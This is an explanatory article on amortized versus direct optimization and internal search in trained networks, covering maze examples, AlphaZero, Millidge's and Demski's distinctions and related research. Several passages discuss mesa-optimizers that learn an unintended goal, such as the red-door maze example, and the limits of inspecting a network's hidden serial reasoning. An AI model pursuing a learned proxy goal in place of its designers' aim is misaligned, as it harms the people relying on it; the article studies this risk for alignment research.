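# Amortized policies and internal search in learned networks

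## Two ways a trained network can choose well

A neural network can come to act well in two ways. Training can build good answers into the network so that it outputs them directly when run, which is usually called amortized optimization. Or the network can do internal search, optimizing each time it runs by generating candidate answers, evaluating them against some criterion and keeping the better ones. The two can look the same from the outside. The difference matters in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend, because *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) linked a particular danger to search. A network that searches needs a criterion to search by, and that criterion comes from training rather than directly from its programmers.

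### Three programs for one grid

A simple example is a grid of five rows and five columns in which each cell is either free or a wall. A marker starts at the left end of the middle row and has to reach the right end in as few moves as possible, going one cell up, down, left or right at a time. *Performative Thinking?* (2025) uses a larger version of the same task, with grids of 30 by 30. Suppose the training set holds only four grids, one with no walls and three with a single wall in the second, third or fourth cell of the middle row. The left grid below is from the training set and the right grid is new (S is the start, G the goal, # a wall).

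```
  training grid        new grid

  . . . . .            . . # . .
  . . . . .            . . # . .
  S . # . G            S . # . G
  . . . . .            . . . . .
  . . . . .            . . . . .
```

A table of four stored answers covers the training set. Its entry for the left-hand grid is "right, up, right, right, right, down".

Three rules of thumb together do equally well: go right if the next cell is free, go up if it isn't, and go down to the goal once in its column.

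Breadth-first search is a procedure that uses neither. It lists the routes of one move, then those of two moves, and so on, dropping any route that hits a wall or reaches a cell that a shorter route has already reached. It stops when a route reaches the goal. If several routes reach the goal in the same number of moves, it picks the one that goes right earliest, then breaks any remaining tie by picking the one that goes up earliest.

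The programs produce the same moves on all four training grids but differ on the new grid. The table has no entry for it. The rules of thumb send the marker right once and then up into the top row, where it gets stuck between a wall and the edge of the grid. The search finds a path: right, down, right, right, right, up.

A bigger table would fix the first failure, but it would need a very large number of entries. If any two cells can be the start and goal, there are 25 × 24 × 2²³ five-by-five grids, about five billion, and about 2 × 10²² eight-by-eight grids. Better rules would fix the failure with less storage, and some work very well. *Library of Layers (LoL)* (2026) uses five strategies to generate worked examples for eight-by-eight mazes, and one of them, dead-end filling, never compares two routes. It walls off every free cell, other than the start and the goal, that has only one free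 neighbour, and repeats until there are no such cells. In a maze without loops, the remaining free cells form the route.

Filling dead ends is not enough in a maze with loops, because both sides of a loop remain open and the choice between them depends on distance. *Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000x Faster than Looped Models* (2026) reports this failure in a small trained network that had learned to fill dead ends. This kind of network solved none of the test mazes with loops when it had no place to store distances to the goal, and 99.9% of them with one extra layer for those distances and less than 30 seconds of training.

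### Weights, training and what a network may have learned

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. A computer turns the input, here the grid, into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function, such as setting negative results to zero. The layers' outputs, called activations, depend on the input, while the weights are fixed once training ends. A forward pass is one run from input to output with the weights fixed.

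Training sets the weights by gradient descent. A loss function L measures how far the network's outputs fall from the wanted ones on some training examples. Calculus then gives the direction in which a small change to each weight would lower the loss, and the training program moves every weight w a little that way:

w ← w − α · ∂L/∂w

where α is a small step size. The program repeats this many times over. In reinforcement learning, where a network learns from rewards for what it does and not from worked answers, the same kind of step can raise the expected reward. Either way the formula is indifferent to how the network arrives at its outputs. The table, the rules and the search have identical outputs on the four training grids and therefore identical loss, so the loss on those grids cannot tell them apart.

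Reinforcement learning also supplies names for the things a network might have learned. A policy is a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does, and in this sense all three programs are policies. A value function gives, for each state, the total reward to expect from there on. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states the condition that the best possible values satisfy, known as Bellman's equation:

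V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ · E V(s′) ]

Here s is the present state, a an action, R the immediate reward, s′ the next state, E an average over possible outcomes, and γ a discount between 0 and 1 on later rewards. Nothing on the grid is random. With a reward of −1 per move and no discount, the value of the goal is 0, and the value of any other cell is −1 plus the best value among its free neighbours. Each cell's value is therefore minus the number of moves in the shortest route to the goal. After one move to the right on the new grid, the cell above has value −6 and the cell below −4, so a policy that steps to the neighbour with the highest value goes down without tracing a route. The values must already have been computed, either during training or when the move is being chosen.

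A world model predicts what follows from an action. The grid's world model is almost trivial. Given a cell and a move, it returns the next cell, or the same cell if a wall is in the way. Search needs a world model of some kind because it tries out moves without making them. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) use "decision-time planning" to mean choosing an action by predicting and evaluating the consequences of future actions, and note that researchers conventionally associate it with systems that have an explicit world model. Systems without an explicit world model are called model-free.

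Tree search applies a world model repeatedly. The present state is the root, each possible move is a branch, and each branch ends in a new state with branches of its own. With four moves available at every step, there are 4,096 sequences of six moves and nearly 17 million of twelve, so practical programs reduce the size of the tree. Breadth-first search merges routes that reach the same cell. Other programs stop partway and score the position with a value function.

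Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of possible future states, round by round. In each round it follows a path through the existing tree, favouring moves that have done well or that it has seldom tried, and adds a new state at the end. It then estimates how good that state is, in the basic version by playing on from it more or less at random, and uses the result to update every state along the path. The tree therefore grows deepest where the prospects look best; *A Comprehensive Survey of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the growth as incremental and asymmetric. MuZero, a game-playing system, runs this search over a learned world model and uses a learned policy to propose the moves worth trying. It thus combines answers stored in the policy with answers freshly computed by the search. Programmers wrote MuZero's search loop, however, and it is harder to establish whether training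 alone can produce anything like it inside a network.

### A network that learned Manhattan

The gap between familiar and unfamiliar grids shows up in real networks. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained several transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides through Manhattan. Transformers are the type of network behind today's language models, and they read and produce sequences of symbols called tokens. The transformer trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new trips. The researchers then forced detours by replacing some of its turns with random legal ones. When each turn had a 1% chance of being replaced, 69% of its routes were still valid. That fell to 8% at a 10% chance and to zero at 50%. A transformer trained on random routes through the same streets still produced valid routes 97% of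 the time, even at 50%.

Vafa and colleagues studied only the routes and concluded that even this sturdier network was far from having recovered the street map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the network's activations and found a highly faithful map. They could identify the taxi's position from the activations with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of the intersections. When they edited the activations to place the taxi at a different intersection, the next turn usually changed to suit the new location. The illegal turns came mostly from interference. Thousands of intersections share a small set of activations, and the signal for the right one weakens on long, unusual rides.

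To choose among legal turns, the network uses what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, a pattern of activations that encodes the direction of the destination. Erasing it left the turns legal but made the network much worse at reaching distant destinations. The transformer that learned from shortest routes also has a working compass but hardly any map, since only 12.7% of intersections passed the same test of position. Outputs were a bad guide to the internals in both cases, because one network found shortest routes on nearly all ordinary trips with a poor map, while another made illegal turns with a good one.

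None of the mechanisms in that analysis generates several routes and compares them. A compass is more like the rules of thumb than the search procedure, even when it works alongside an accurate map. Finding a world model inside a network is therefore not enough to show that the network searches.

### Room for serial computation

How much a network can search depends partly on how many steps it can take in sequence. In the maze network that stores distances, information spreads from the goal one cell per update, so a cell at distance d first registers after d + 1 updates. The longest distances took 152 updates. That number depends on the method, and some methods need fewer steps. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) cites a proof by Merrill and Sabharwal that a transformer whose number of layers grows only as the logarithm of the problem's size can decide whether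 two points in a network of paths are connected.

An ordinary transformer runs every forward pass through the same number of layers, however hard the problem. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures how much serial computation this allows. It breaks the network into elementary operations on at most two numbers each and counts the longest chain in which each operation depends on the one before. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized language model, the chain is at most 11,662 operations long at full input length. The count is restricted to circuits of reasonable size, since a giant lookup table can reproduce any function at small depth by storing every answer. Under widely believed conjectures, no shallow circuit solves the general problem of planning in an environment with random events. Brown-Cohen and colleagues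 infer that limited depth would make it hard for a network to do much planning within a single pass.

Recurrence allows more steps of computation by feeding activations back into the network, so that the same weights are applied repeatedly. Some recurrent networks carry activations from one token to the next, while others run the same block of layers several times before answering. *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* (2026) examines a maze-solving network of the second kind, trained only on 9-by-9 mazes. On average, the answer for a point in the maze stopped changing after about 6 rounds at that size and after about 20 on 33-by-33 mazes, though the test covered one network and 32 mazes of each size.

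Chain of thought is reasoning that a language model writes out before it answers. The model produces one token per forward pass and reads it back in the next, so each token adds another pass through all the layers. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026) reports a proof by Li and colleagues that a transformer of constant depth can simulate any circuit with as many logic gates as the transformer has reasoning steps. For a model with L layers, activations of D numbers and T tokens in total, N of them reasoning tokens, the formulas of Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the following limits on the growth of the serial chain.

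| Arrangement | Longest serial chain grows at most as | What lengthens it after training |
|---|---|---|
| One forward pass of a transformer | L (log T + log D) | Only a longer input, and barely |
| Recurrence from token to token | (L + T) log D | A longer input |
| Chain of thought | N · L (log T + log D) | More written reasoning |

They count only the computation between one readable token and the next, because they are concerned with reasoning that nobody can inspect. A written chain of thought therefore adds almost nothing to their count.

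Reasoning before answering can make a large difference. Rodríguez Salgado (2026), in *From Pixels to BFS*, gave images of mazes to leading models of spring 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 15 of 100 with its reasoning switched off, 92 at low reasoning effort and 96 at medium. Anthropic's Claude models, whose reasoning was visible, searched in prose. They copied the maze into a text grid, tried paths, backed up when they hit a wall, and counted and compared steps. On larger, 20-by-20 mazes, GPT-5.5 solved only four of ten and ran out of tokens on two of the ten. This search takes place in words across many forward passes, so these results don't show what happens inside a single pass.

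### Search and the wrong goal

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by its internal structure, as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score high on an objective represented inside it. They call a learned network of this kind a mesa-optimizer. They illustrate the danger with another maze, where a network earns reward for reaching a door and every door in training happens to be red. Reaching doors and reaching red things would therefore earn the same reward in training. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the network may still navigate skillfully but reliably go to the red objects.

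A search procedure with "red" as its criterion would behave like that. A program that works like a compass, pointing to the nearest red thing without comparing routes, would seem to do the same. Hubinger and colleagues assumed that search is enough to make a system's objectives coherent, but added in a footnote that it was unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that. Which of these programs do trained networks contain, and does the answer affect whether they pursue the wrong goal?

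## Amortized and direct optimization

To amortize a cost is to spread it out, as a borrower does by repaying a loan in instalments. The word came into machine learning through probabilistic inference, the task of working out how likely hidden causes are, given observations. *Learning Stochastic Inverses* (Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman, 2013) used "amortized inference" for algorithms that do much of their computing in advance so that they can answer many later queries quickly.

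Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, argued that people also amortize inference. Most inference algorithms are memoryless, so answering the same query twice takes as much work as answering two different ones. Human vision doesn't seem to work like that. Their example is a picture of a dalmatian that most viewers find very hard to make out at first, but recognize immediately once they have seen the dog in it.

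They also ran two experiments. In one, 146 people studied a hierarchy of military officers whom an enemy was trying to bribe. An officer defected with probability 0.7 if his superior had defected and 0.3 if the superior had stayed loyal. Half the participants answered a simple question before a harder one that contained it, and half answered the simple question afterwards. Answers to the two questions were modestly correlated (0.28) when the simple question came first, but not significantly correlated when it came afterwards. In the other experiment, people who had already seen the simple question also answered the harder one faster, relative to a similar question that gave them nothing to reuse.

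The variational autoencoder made the idea standard in machine learning. In *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, Kingma and Welling (2013) trained a network, the encoder, to estimate the hidden variables behind each piece of data. These variables are a short list of numbers from which a decoder generates data such as images. Older methods optimized a separate estimate for every image. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) calls sharing one encoder across all images "amortized variational inference" and credits Gershman and Goodman.

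### The two problems in symbols

Let z be a hidden quantity, such as the true temperature, and x an observation, such as a noisy thermometer reading. The posterior p(z | x) is the probability distribution of z given x. It is often too expensive to compute exactly, so variational inference looks for the closest match within a simple family q(z; λ), where λ might be a mean and a variance. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

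KL(q ‖ p) = E_q [ log q(z; λ) − log p(z | x) ]

It is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. Direct optimization solves a new problem for each x:

λ*(x) = argmin_λ KL( q(z; λ) ‖ p(z | x) )

Here argmin_λ means the λ that makes the expression smallest. Amortized optimization solves a single problem, whose solution is a function f_φ that predicts λ for every x:

φ* = argmin_φ E_x KL( q(z; f_φ(x)) ‖ p(z | x) )

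In direct optimization, a program starts with an initial λ, improves it over many gradient steps, and repeats this for each new x. In amortized optimization, the gradient steps adjust φ, the weights of a network that then computes λ for each new x in one forward pass.

Both programs can minimize the divergence without computing the posterior. The divergence equals log p(x) minus the evidence lower bound, E_q [ log p(x, z) − log q(z; λ) ], which uses the joint distribution of x and z instead of the posterior. Since log p(x) does not depend on λ, raising the bound lowers the divergence by the same amount.

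Suppose z follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and x is z plus independent noise with the same distribution. The posterior for z given x is then normal with mean x/2 and variance 1/2. A direct optimizer finds a mean of 1 for x = 2, and has to run again to find the mean of −1.5 for x = −3. An amortized optimizer has to learn only the slope of 1/2 and the constant variance. Margossian and Blei (2023), in *Amortized Variational Inference*, analyse a similar model in which all the observations also share an unknown offset. In that model, three learned numbers are enough to match the result of optimizing for each observation separately, however many observations there are.

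Inference is one case of a more general problem, which Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, writes as y*(x) = argmin_y f(y; x). For the grids described earlier, x is the layout, y is a route to the goal and f is the number of moves. Amos calls a model fully amortized if it doesn't use f after training, and semi-amortized if it does, typically to refine its answer over several steps. Such a model can be trained on problems that a solver has already solved, or by scoring its own outputs with f, which requires no solved examples. Variational autoencoders learn in the second way.

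### The amortization gap

One function for every problem usually does somewhat worse than a separate optimization for each. Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, define the amortization gap as the difference:

KL( q(z; f_φ(x)) ‖ p(z | x) ) − KL( q(z; λ*(x)) ‖ p(z | x) )

The amortization gap can't be negative, because λ*(x) is by definition the best choice for that x. The divergence that remains at λ*(x) is the approximation gap, which arises because the family q is too simple to match the posterior.

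Cremer and colleagues measured both gaps by optimizing λ separately for each image in a sample of the training set. For handwritten digits, the amortization gap was 1.34 nats (a unit of log-probability) and the approximation gap was 1.43. The figures were 4.22 and 3.06 for pictures of clothing, and 37.47 and 14.75 for simplified colour photographs. Amortization accounted for a larger share of the total error on harder images.

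Limited capacity is one source of the gap. A small network may be unable to represent the map from x to λ*(x). When Cremer and colleagues widened the encoder's layers from 200 units to 500, the amortization gap fell to 1.11 on digits and 3.09 on clothing. They also trained an encoder with no hidden layers to work with a fixed decoder for digits, and its gap was 43.22.

The other source of error is limited data. A network can fit its training examples closely and still predict poorly on new ones. *Generalization Gap in Amortized Inference* (2022) separates this error from the decoder's overfitting. Enlarging the encoder to reduce the first source of error can worsen the second, because a larger encoder can overfit more easily. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) therefore recommends deliberately restricting the encoder's capacity. Both problems can occur in one network. *OneFlowSBI*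 (2026) trains one network to answer several kinds of query and compares it with specialized models. The network lost accuracy mainly on the most demanding query, which had 20 dimensions and received only 20% of the training.

Sometimes neither a bigger network nor more data helps. Margossian and Blei give the example of a hidden Markov model, a model of a sequence in which each hidden state depends on the one before. Two identical observations can have different best answers because their neighbours differ, but a function that receives only the observation must give both the same answer.

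*A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) describes a compromise in which the network proposes λ and further optimization improves it for the case at hand. This narrows the gap but loses some of the time saved.

### When amortizing pays

Let T be the cost of preparing the network, including any solved examples, S the cost of solving one problem by search, and c the cost of one forward pass. For n problems, search costs nS and amortization costs T + nc. The two are equal at

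n = T / (S − c)

Suppose a search program takes 1 second per maze and solves a million mazes to produce training examples. Training then takes another 500,000 seconds, so T is 1.5 million seconds, or about 17 days. If the trained network solves each maze in 0.01 seconds, it starts to save time overall after 1.5 million / 0.99 ≈ 1.52 million new mazes. For ten million new mazes, search would take about 116 days, while the network would take about 18.5 days, including preparation.

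Making the network a hundred times faster would hardly change the break-even point, which would still be just over 1.5 million mazes. The speed of the search matters much more. If the search took only 0.02 seconds per maze, the training examples would take less time to produce and T would fall to 520,000 seconds, but the network would save only 0.01 seconds per maze and would need 52 million mazes to break even.

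The savings can be much larger than in this example. Amos found that the encoder of a variational autoencoder took 0.4 milliseconds to process a batch of 1,024 digit images, while an optimizer starting from scratch took about 8 seconds to reach the same quality. Training an autoencoder requires solving this problem at every step, so amortization can shorten training from months to hours.

The formula assumes that both methods give equally good answers and that new problems resemble the old ones. Amos warns that amortized methods typically cannot match the accuracy of standard solvers, and that learning the map often takes more computation than solving the original problems. T is also hard to know in advance. *Mitigating Representation Gaps in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Auxiliary Supervision* (2026) notes that practitioners have to iterate over network designs and training strategies,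 and T should include the failed attempts.

When wrong answers are easy to detect, Amos suggests passing the failed problems to a slower solver. If one maze in ten in the first example went back to the search program, and checking took no time, the average time per maze would be 0.01 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.11 seconds. The break-even point would rise only to about 1.69 million.

### Millidge's distinction and the limit of unlimited compute

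Beren Millidge's essay *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, written at the AI company Conjecture, applied the terms to AI systems in general. A direct optimizer computes the best response to each situation as it arises. Millidge's standard example is Monte Carlo tree search. An amortized optimizer learns a function from a dataset of inputs and successful solutions, then applies that function to new inputs. By this definition, nearly all current machine learning is amortized, including training language models to predict text. The definition is narrower than Amos's in one respect, because it requires a dataset of solutions, which a model trained by scoring its own outputs doesn't have.

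One reader of the essay gives an example from language models. Developers often train a reward model, a network that scores answers roughly as human raters would. They can then use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model until it tends to produce high-scoring answers on the first attempt, which amortizes the work of finding them. Or they can leave the language model unchanged, generate many answers to each question, and keep the one with the highest score.

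Millidge also claims that, with unlimited compute, a direct optimizer would find the best solution to the problem, while an amortized one would learn the best possible model of its data. That model would give the exact probability of each solution given the examples the optimizer had seen. An amortized optimizer trained on human chess games would predict human moves perfectly but would not necessarily play perfect chess.

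One reader objects that Millidge's formula for direct optimization measures the divergence of q from the joint distribution of data and parameters, when it should use the posterior. The posterior version is clearer, but for a fixed x the two expressions differ only by log p(x), so the same q minimizes both. The formula for amortized optimization does contain a notational error, since it minimizes over φ but labels the result θ. The same reader asks why a definition about choosing actions should rest on variational inference, and proposes an argmin over possible outputs for direct optimization and a fitted function for amortized optimization. These simpler formulas are close to Amos's general form and preserve the distinction.

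A more serious objection, from another reader, is that in reinforcement learning extra compute would mostly go into gathering more experience, and unlimited experience could include the solutions that a direct optimizer would find. The claim therefore depends on holding the dataset fixed. If the dataset contained the optimal answer to every problem, a flexible enough network would have its lowest error exactly when f_φ(x) = λ*(x), and the two methods would agree. Margossian and Blei prove that such a function exists for a broad class of models, and in their experiments a sufficiently expressive network often reached the same solution faster than separate optimization did. So the two methods can differ in the limit only when the data are incomplete or suboptimal, or when the function lacks information it needs.

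A further comment accuses Millidge of confusing how current networks generalize with what machine learning can produce in principle. Millidge partly concedes this in a postscript to the essay. For some problems, the best way to map inputs to solutions may be to solve each problem as it arrives, so amortized training could build a direct optimizer inside the network. "Amortized" therefore describes how training produced the map but does not specify what the network computes when it runs. This matters for Millidge's view that amortized systems are likely to be safer.

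### World models, habits and plans

In reinforcement learning, Millidge links amortized optimization to model-free methods, which learn a policy or a value function, and direct optimization to model-based methods, which plan with a world model. The match is good for typical systems but not exact, because a world model is a kind of knowledge, while amortization concerns when the optimizing happens. Amos's survey includes both amortized and direct methods, with and without a world model.

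| | Without a world model | With a world model |
|---|---|---|
| Optimization during training | A policy learns to output the action with the highest learned value | A policy learns from predicted futures, then runs without predicting any |
| Optimization at each decision | A program searches for the action with the highest learned value | A program searches over sequences of actions and their predicted results |

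Amos compared the two entries in the left-hand column on a simulated humanoid with 45 numbers describing its state and 17 joint torques to set. The learned policy was about 1,000 times faster than an optimizer that searched for the best torques from scratch in each state. Amos also cautions that a stronger optimizer may perform worse on the real system, because learned values contain errors and the optimizer may select actions whose value the network overestimates.

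The two approaches also respond differently to change. If a bridge closes, a stored policy keeps producing the same actions until further training corrects it, while a planner changes its route as soon as its world model includes the closure.

People seem to use both amortized and direct optimization. According to Millidge's summary of cognitive science research, they rely almost entirely on stored responses when a task is familiar or when they are distracted or multitasking, but can plan with a model when a task is new and they have the energy. For example, a commuter drives the usual route without thinking but works out a detour when the road is closed. Most artificial systems that combine the two methods divide the work between them in a fixed way, whereas people can shift between habit and planning as the situation requires. People can also combine the two within a single judgement, as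 Gershman and Goodman's participants did when they used an earlier answer as one step of a new calculation.

### How AlphaZero turns search into policy

AlphaZero, which DeepMind built to play chess, shogi and Go, combines amortized and direct optimization in a loop. For any position s, its single network outputs a probability P(s, a) for each legal move a and a value v between −1 and 1 that predicts the result of the game. The network starts with random weights, and the program is given the rules but no human games to learn from.

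1. The program plays against itself. Before each move it runs 800 rounds of Monte Carlo tree search from the current position. In each round it moves down the tree, always taking the move with the highest value of

   Q(s, a) + k · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the average value found so far after that move, N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried it, N(s) is the total for all moves in the position, and k sets the weight on exploration. The search therefore tries the network's favoured moves early, but tries them less often if the results are poor.

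2. When a round reaches a position outside the tree, the network evaluates it, and v takes the place of playing the game out. The sign of v is reversed at alternate levels of the path because the players have opposite interests.

3. After the last round, the program calculates each move's share of the visits, π(a) = N(s, a) / N(s), and uses these shares to pick the move that it actually plays. It stores the position together with π.

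4. At the end of the game it adds the result r to every stored position: 1 for a win by the player to move, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

5. Gradient descent adjusts the network to reduce (r − v)² − Σₐ π(a) log P(s, a), plus a small penalty on large weights. The squared term pulls the predicted value towards the actual result, and the sum pulls the network's move probabilities towards the search's visit shares.

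6. The updated network guides the search in the next games.

Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The search finds a strong reply to the first move, so it gives the three moves 200, 560 and 40 of its 800 visits. The training target is each move's share of the visits, or 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05. After enough such examples, the network will give the second move the highest probability in similar positions before any search.

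The search is a direct optimizer that produces the examples from which the network learns an amortized policy. Each example takes hundreds of network evaluations to produce, while the finished policy can suggest a move in one. A better policy also makes the search more efficient, because fewer rounds go to bad moves. Increasing T in the cost formula therefore improves what the program can find for a given S.

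AlphaZero also supports the objection about data. Millidge contrasts a tree search that needs only the rules of chess with an amortized player that would have to see millions of games. AlphaZero's network learned from millions of games, but the program generated them itself, so more compute produced more and better data. This can continue as long as the search finds better moves than the policy proposes. If π equaled P in every position, training on the search results would no longer improve the move probabilities.

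## Selection and control

Amortized and direct optimization differ in when optimization happens. Abram Demski's essay *Selection vs Control* (2019) instead divides optimization by whether a process can try out its options before committing to one. Demski wrote it in response to Hubinger and colleagues, whose definition of an optimizer covers only systems that search.

His standard example of selection is simulated annealing, a method that makes random changes to a candidate solution and accepts fewer changes that make it worse as it goes on. The candidate might be a set of weights for a neural network. The program scores it, tries another, and outputs one candidate after many rounds. It can construct any candidate in the space and gets direct feedback on each one it tries. Trying a bad candidate wastes only time, because earlier trials don't change how good a later candidate is and only the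 final output matters.

A heat-seeking missile is the standard example of control. It corrects its course using sensor readings, but it flies only one path and can't try again if it misses. Each turn affects both the outcome and the turns available afterwards. *Control vs Selection* (2024) gives a contrasting example of selection, a device that can teleport its user to any point in space and back as many times as it takes to find the target.

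### Measuring success against what did not happen

Demski starts from a measure in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power*:

optimization power = log₂(1/p)

Here p is the probability that a random draw from the possibilities would be at least as good as the actual result. On the new grid in the first section, 4 of the 4,096 sequences of six moves reach the goal. If a program finds one of them, p is 1/1,024 and the program scores 10 bits.

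The search program has an explicit list of possibilities and an explicit criterion. The missile makes only one flight, so p depends on what an unguided missile would have done. If a missile with its fins locked would hit one time in 1,000, the guidance system scores about 10 bits. If the comparison is instead with a missile whose fins move at random, and that missile would hit one time in a million, the same guidance system scores about 20 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* uses a default distribution, the outcomes to expect if the system does nothing or takes some default action, but somebody still has to choose the default. The goal can be just as unclear, because a controller need not represent one anywhere.

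A simpler test is whether the goal would be achieved less well without the system. Daniel Filan's *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* argues that this test gives both false positives and false negatives. A bottle cap passes because the water could spill without it, but the cap optimizes nothing. A missile, which is a real optimizer, would fail if a second missile were ready to hit the target whenever the first one missed, because removing the first would not change the result.

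### From bottle caps to chess programs

Demski works through five cases to ask when a control process starts to look like an agent.

| Case | Sensors | World model | Represented target | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | None to speak of | No | No | No |
| Thermostat | A thermometer | No | Usually a set temperature | No |
| Plant | Many | None apparent | None apparent | No |
| Guided missile | A heat sensor, for example | A simple one that tracks the target | Yes, within the world model | Probably not |
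| Chess program | Input that gives the position | The rules of chess | Yes, as a score for positions | Yes |

Hubinger and colleagues used the bottle cap as an example of something that a designer has optimized but that does not itself optimize. One reader points out that even a cap is slightly like a controller, because until it breaks, it pushes back in proportion to the pressure inside.

A thermostat uses negative feedback. It compares the temperature with a set value and turns on the heating when the room is too cold. Real thermostats store the set value, but a more complicated device with many sensors and actuators could correct deviations without storing its target in any one place. Demski describes plants as very complex thermostats of this sort. They achieve complicated goals in complicated environments without any apparent representation of those goals.

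The guided missile is the most awkward case for a definition based on search. It may have a world model and an objective represented in that model, yet calculate its course by formula. Demski is unsure how actual missiles work, but one built this way would have no goal as Hubinger and colleagues define the term. The Manhattan network with a good map and a goal compass seems similar. Demski later introduced the term "mesa-control" for learned systems that steer without searching.

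A chess program is a controller because every move in a real game is final, but it picks each move by searching. Demski thinks the best known way to build a very powerful controller is to put a search inside it. He also thinks systems become agent-like before that stage, and suggests that thermostat-like systems could score highly on a measure of "control power" even if they never search.

### Each inside the other

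A chess program can succeed as a selector, by finding the best moves according to its world model and its scores for positions, and still fail as a controller, by losing games. Chess has exact rules, so these failures come mainly from errors in the scores. A robot's world model can also be wrong about the floor, so the robot may fall down the stairs even if it searches that model perfectly.

Selection can also build controllers, as when a training program tries out a robot's control network in simulation and adjusts it. An efficient search also has something like a controller inside it. Each test of a candidate takes computing time that the program can't get back, so the choice of what to test next matters. Demski cites estimation-of-distribution algorithms, which build a model of where good candidates lie. When each test takes a very long time, a program may even plan a sequence of tests,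 as a scientist plans experiments, though Demski adds that the planning usually takes more time than it saves.

### Where the line might fall

Demski considers several ways to make the distinction more exact, one of which is perfect feedback. A selection process can score an option before committing to it, while a missile gets the full result only when it is too late to change course. Selection gradually becomes control as scoring gets harder. If scoring takes almost no computation, a program can check every option and return the best, but if scoring is impossible, it has to get the answer right the first time. Yet many selection processes have imperfect feedback. Gradient descent usually works from noisy estimates of the loss, and a chess search relies on rough scores for later positions. Perfect feedback also doesn't turn a controller into a selection process, since a thermostat with a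 perfect thermometer would still be a controller.

In Demski's account, whether choices affect later choices doesn't fully separate selection from control. Testing one set of weights leaves every other set as good as it was, while a missile that turns left may lose its chance to go right. But in the multi-armed bandit problem, a gambler faces a row of slot machines with fixed but unknown average payouts, and pulling one lever doesn't alter any machine. Demski still regards this as a control problem, because the gambler wins or loses money on every pull and has to weigh trying an uncertain machine against staying with the best one so far.

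Selection and control can be compared to offline and online algorithms. An offline algorithm can try millions of bad candidates as long as the last one is good. An online algorithm has to perform acceptably throughout, which is why a company would hesitate to train a network by gradient descent on a live website. Demski finds this the best criterion so far but rejects it because natural selection looks more like an online algorithm, even though he considers it obviously a selection process.

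Natural selection is a weaker counterexample to the offline–online criterion than the others. A reader of Demski's essay compared it with the essay's description of selection and found that it clearly fits only one of the four features, direct feedback on quality. New organisms arise only by small changes to existing ones, their fitness depends on what has already evolved around them, and there is no final output. Demski had already allowed for small changes, since many search programs also move in small steps, but the other two mismatches remain. If natural selection is not a clear case of selection, the criterion may still hold.

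The last candidate is the difference between internal structure and external effect. Calling something a selection process means that it internally tries options and evaluates them, while calling it a controller means only that it steers effectively, by whatever mechanism. But people can analyse either kind of process in either way. A researcher who measures how well a trained network handles new data treats the whole training run as a single attempt with one result. Conversely, a decision theorist describes a controller in terms of options, beliefs and goals, whether or not it has parts that correspond to them.

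Demski therefore suggests that selection and control may better describe kinds of analysis than kinds of object, though he admits that he is still somewhat confused about the issue. A chess program, for example, requires both analyses. In a reply to the essay, one of Hubinger's co-authors agreed and linked the selection view to the mesa-objective, the criterion that a network's own search uses, and the control view to the objective that the network appears to have, judging from its behaviour.

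If this is right, it makes little sense to ask whether a network is "really" a selector or a controller. Researchers can still ask whether it generates and compares options internally, although it is unclear how precisely they can define that question.

### Searching a map or the territory

John Wentworth's *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* (2021) distinguishes two kinds of search by where the options are. Suppose someone has a pile of rocks and wants the heaviest one that weighs no more than a reference weight. They can search in the territory by using a balance scale on each rock in turn, discarding it if it is heavier than the reference and otherwise keeping it if it is heavier than the best rock so far. Or they can search in the map by weighing every rock, entering the weights in a spreadsheet and running the same comparisons on the numbers. They then have to go back and find the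 right rock.

The algorithm is identical in both cases, but people can make a map before they know the task, and they can arrange its contents however they like. Wentworth calls a map a capital investment. One reader notes that sorting the rocks in advance makes each later search much faster. With 1,000 rocks, sorting takes roughly 10,000 comparisons, and finding the best rock for any reference weight then takes about 10. Searching an unsorted pile takes between 1,000 and 2,000 comparisons each time, so sorting first takes fewer comparisons overall starting somewhere between the sixth and the eleventh reference weight.

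Searching over real objects requires fewer assumptions than searching over a record of them. Someone who compares rocks on a balance only has to trust the balance, while someone who looks up their weights in a spreadsheet also has to trust the recorded weights and the labels on the rocks. Feedback controllers have a similar advantage, because many work well even when the engineer's model of the system is somewhat wrong.

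Wentworth argues that the distinction between map and territory is usually the right one behind selection and control, because options that nobody takes exist only in a model. His own example of a person with a balance fits this poorly. The person tries and compares real rocks before keeping one, which is selection by Demski's description but happens in the territory. Another reader objects that a map is also physical, so the difference is only in where the information is stored. That is true, but the location matters for a neural network, because a network that searches a map must have the map somewhere in its activations or weights, where researchers can look for it. Wentworth ends by asking how to recognize such a map, or a search running on it.

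### Systems that return to a target

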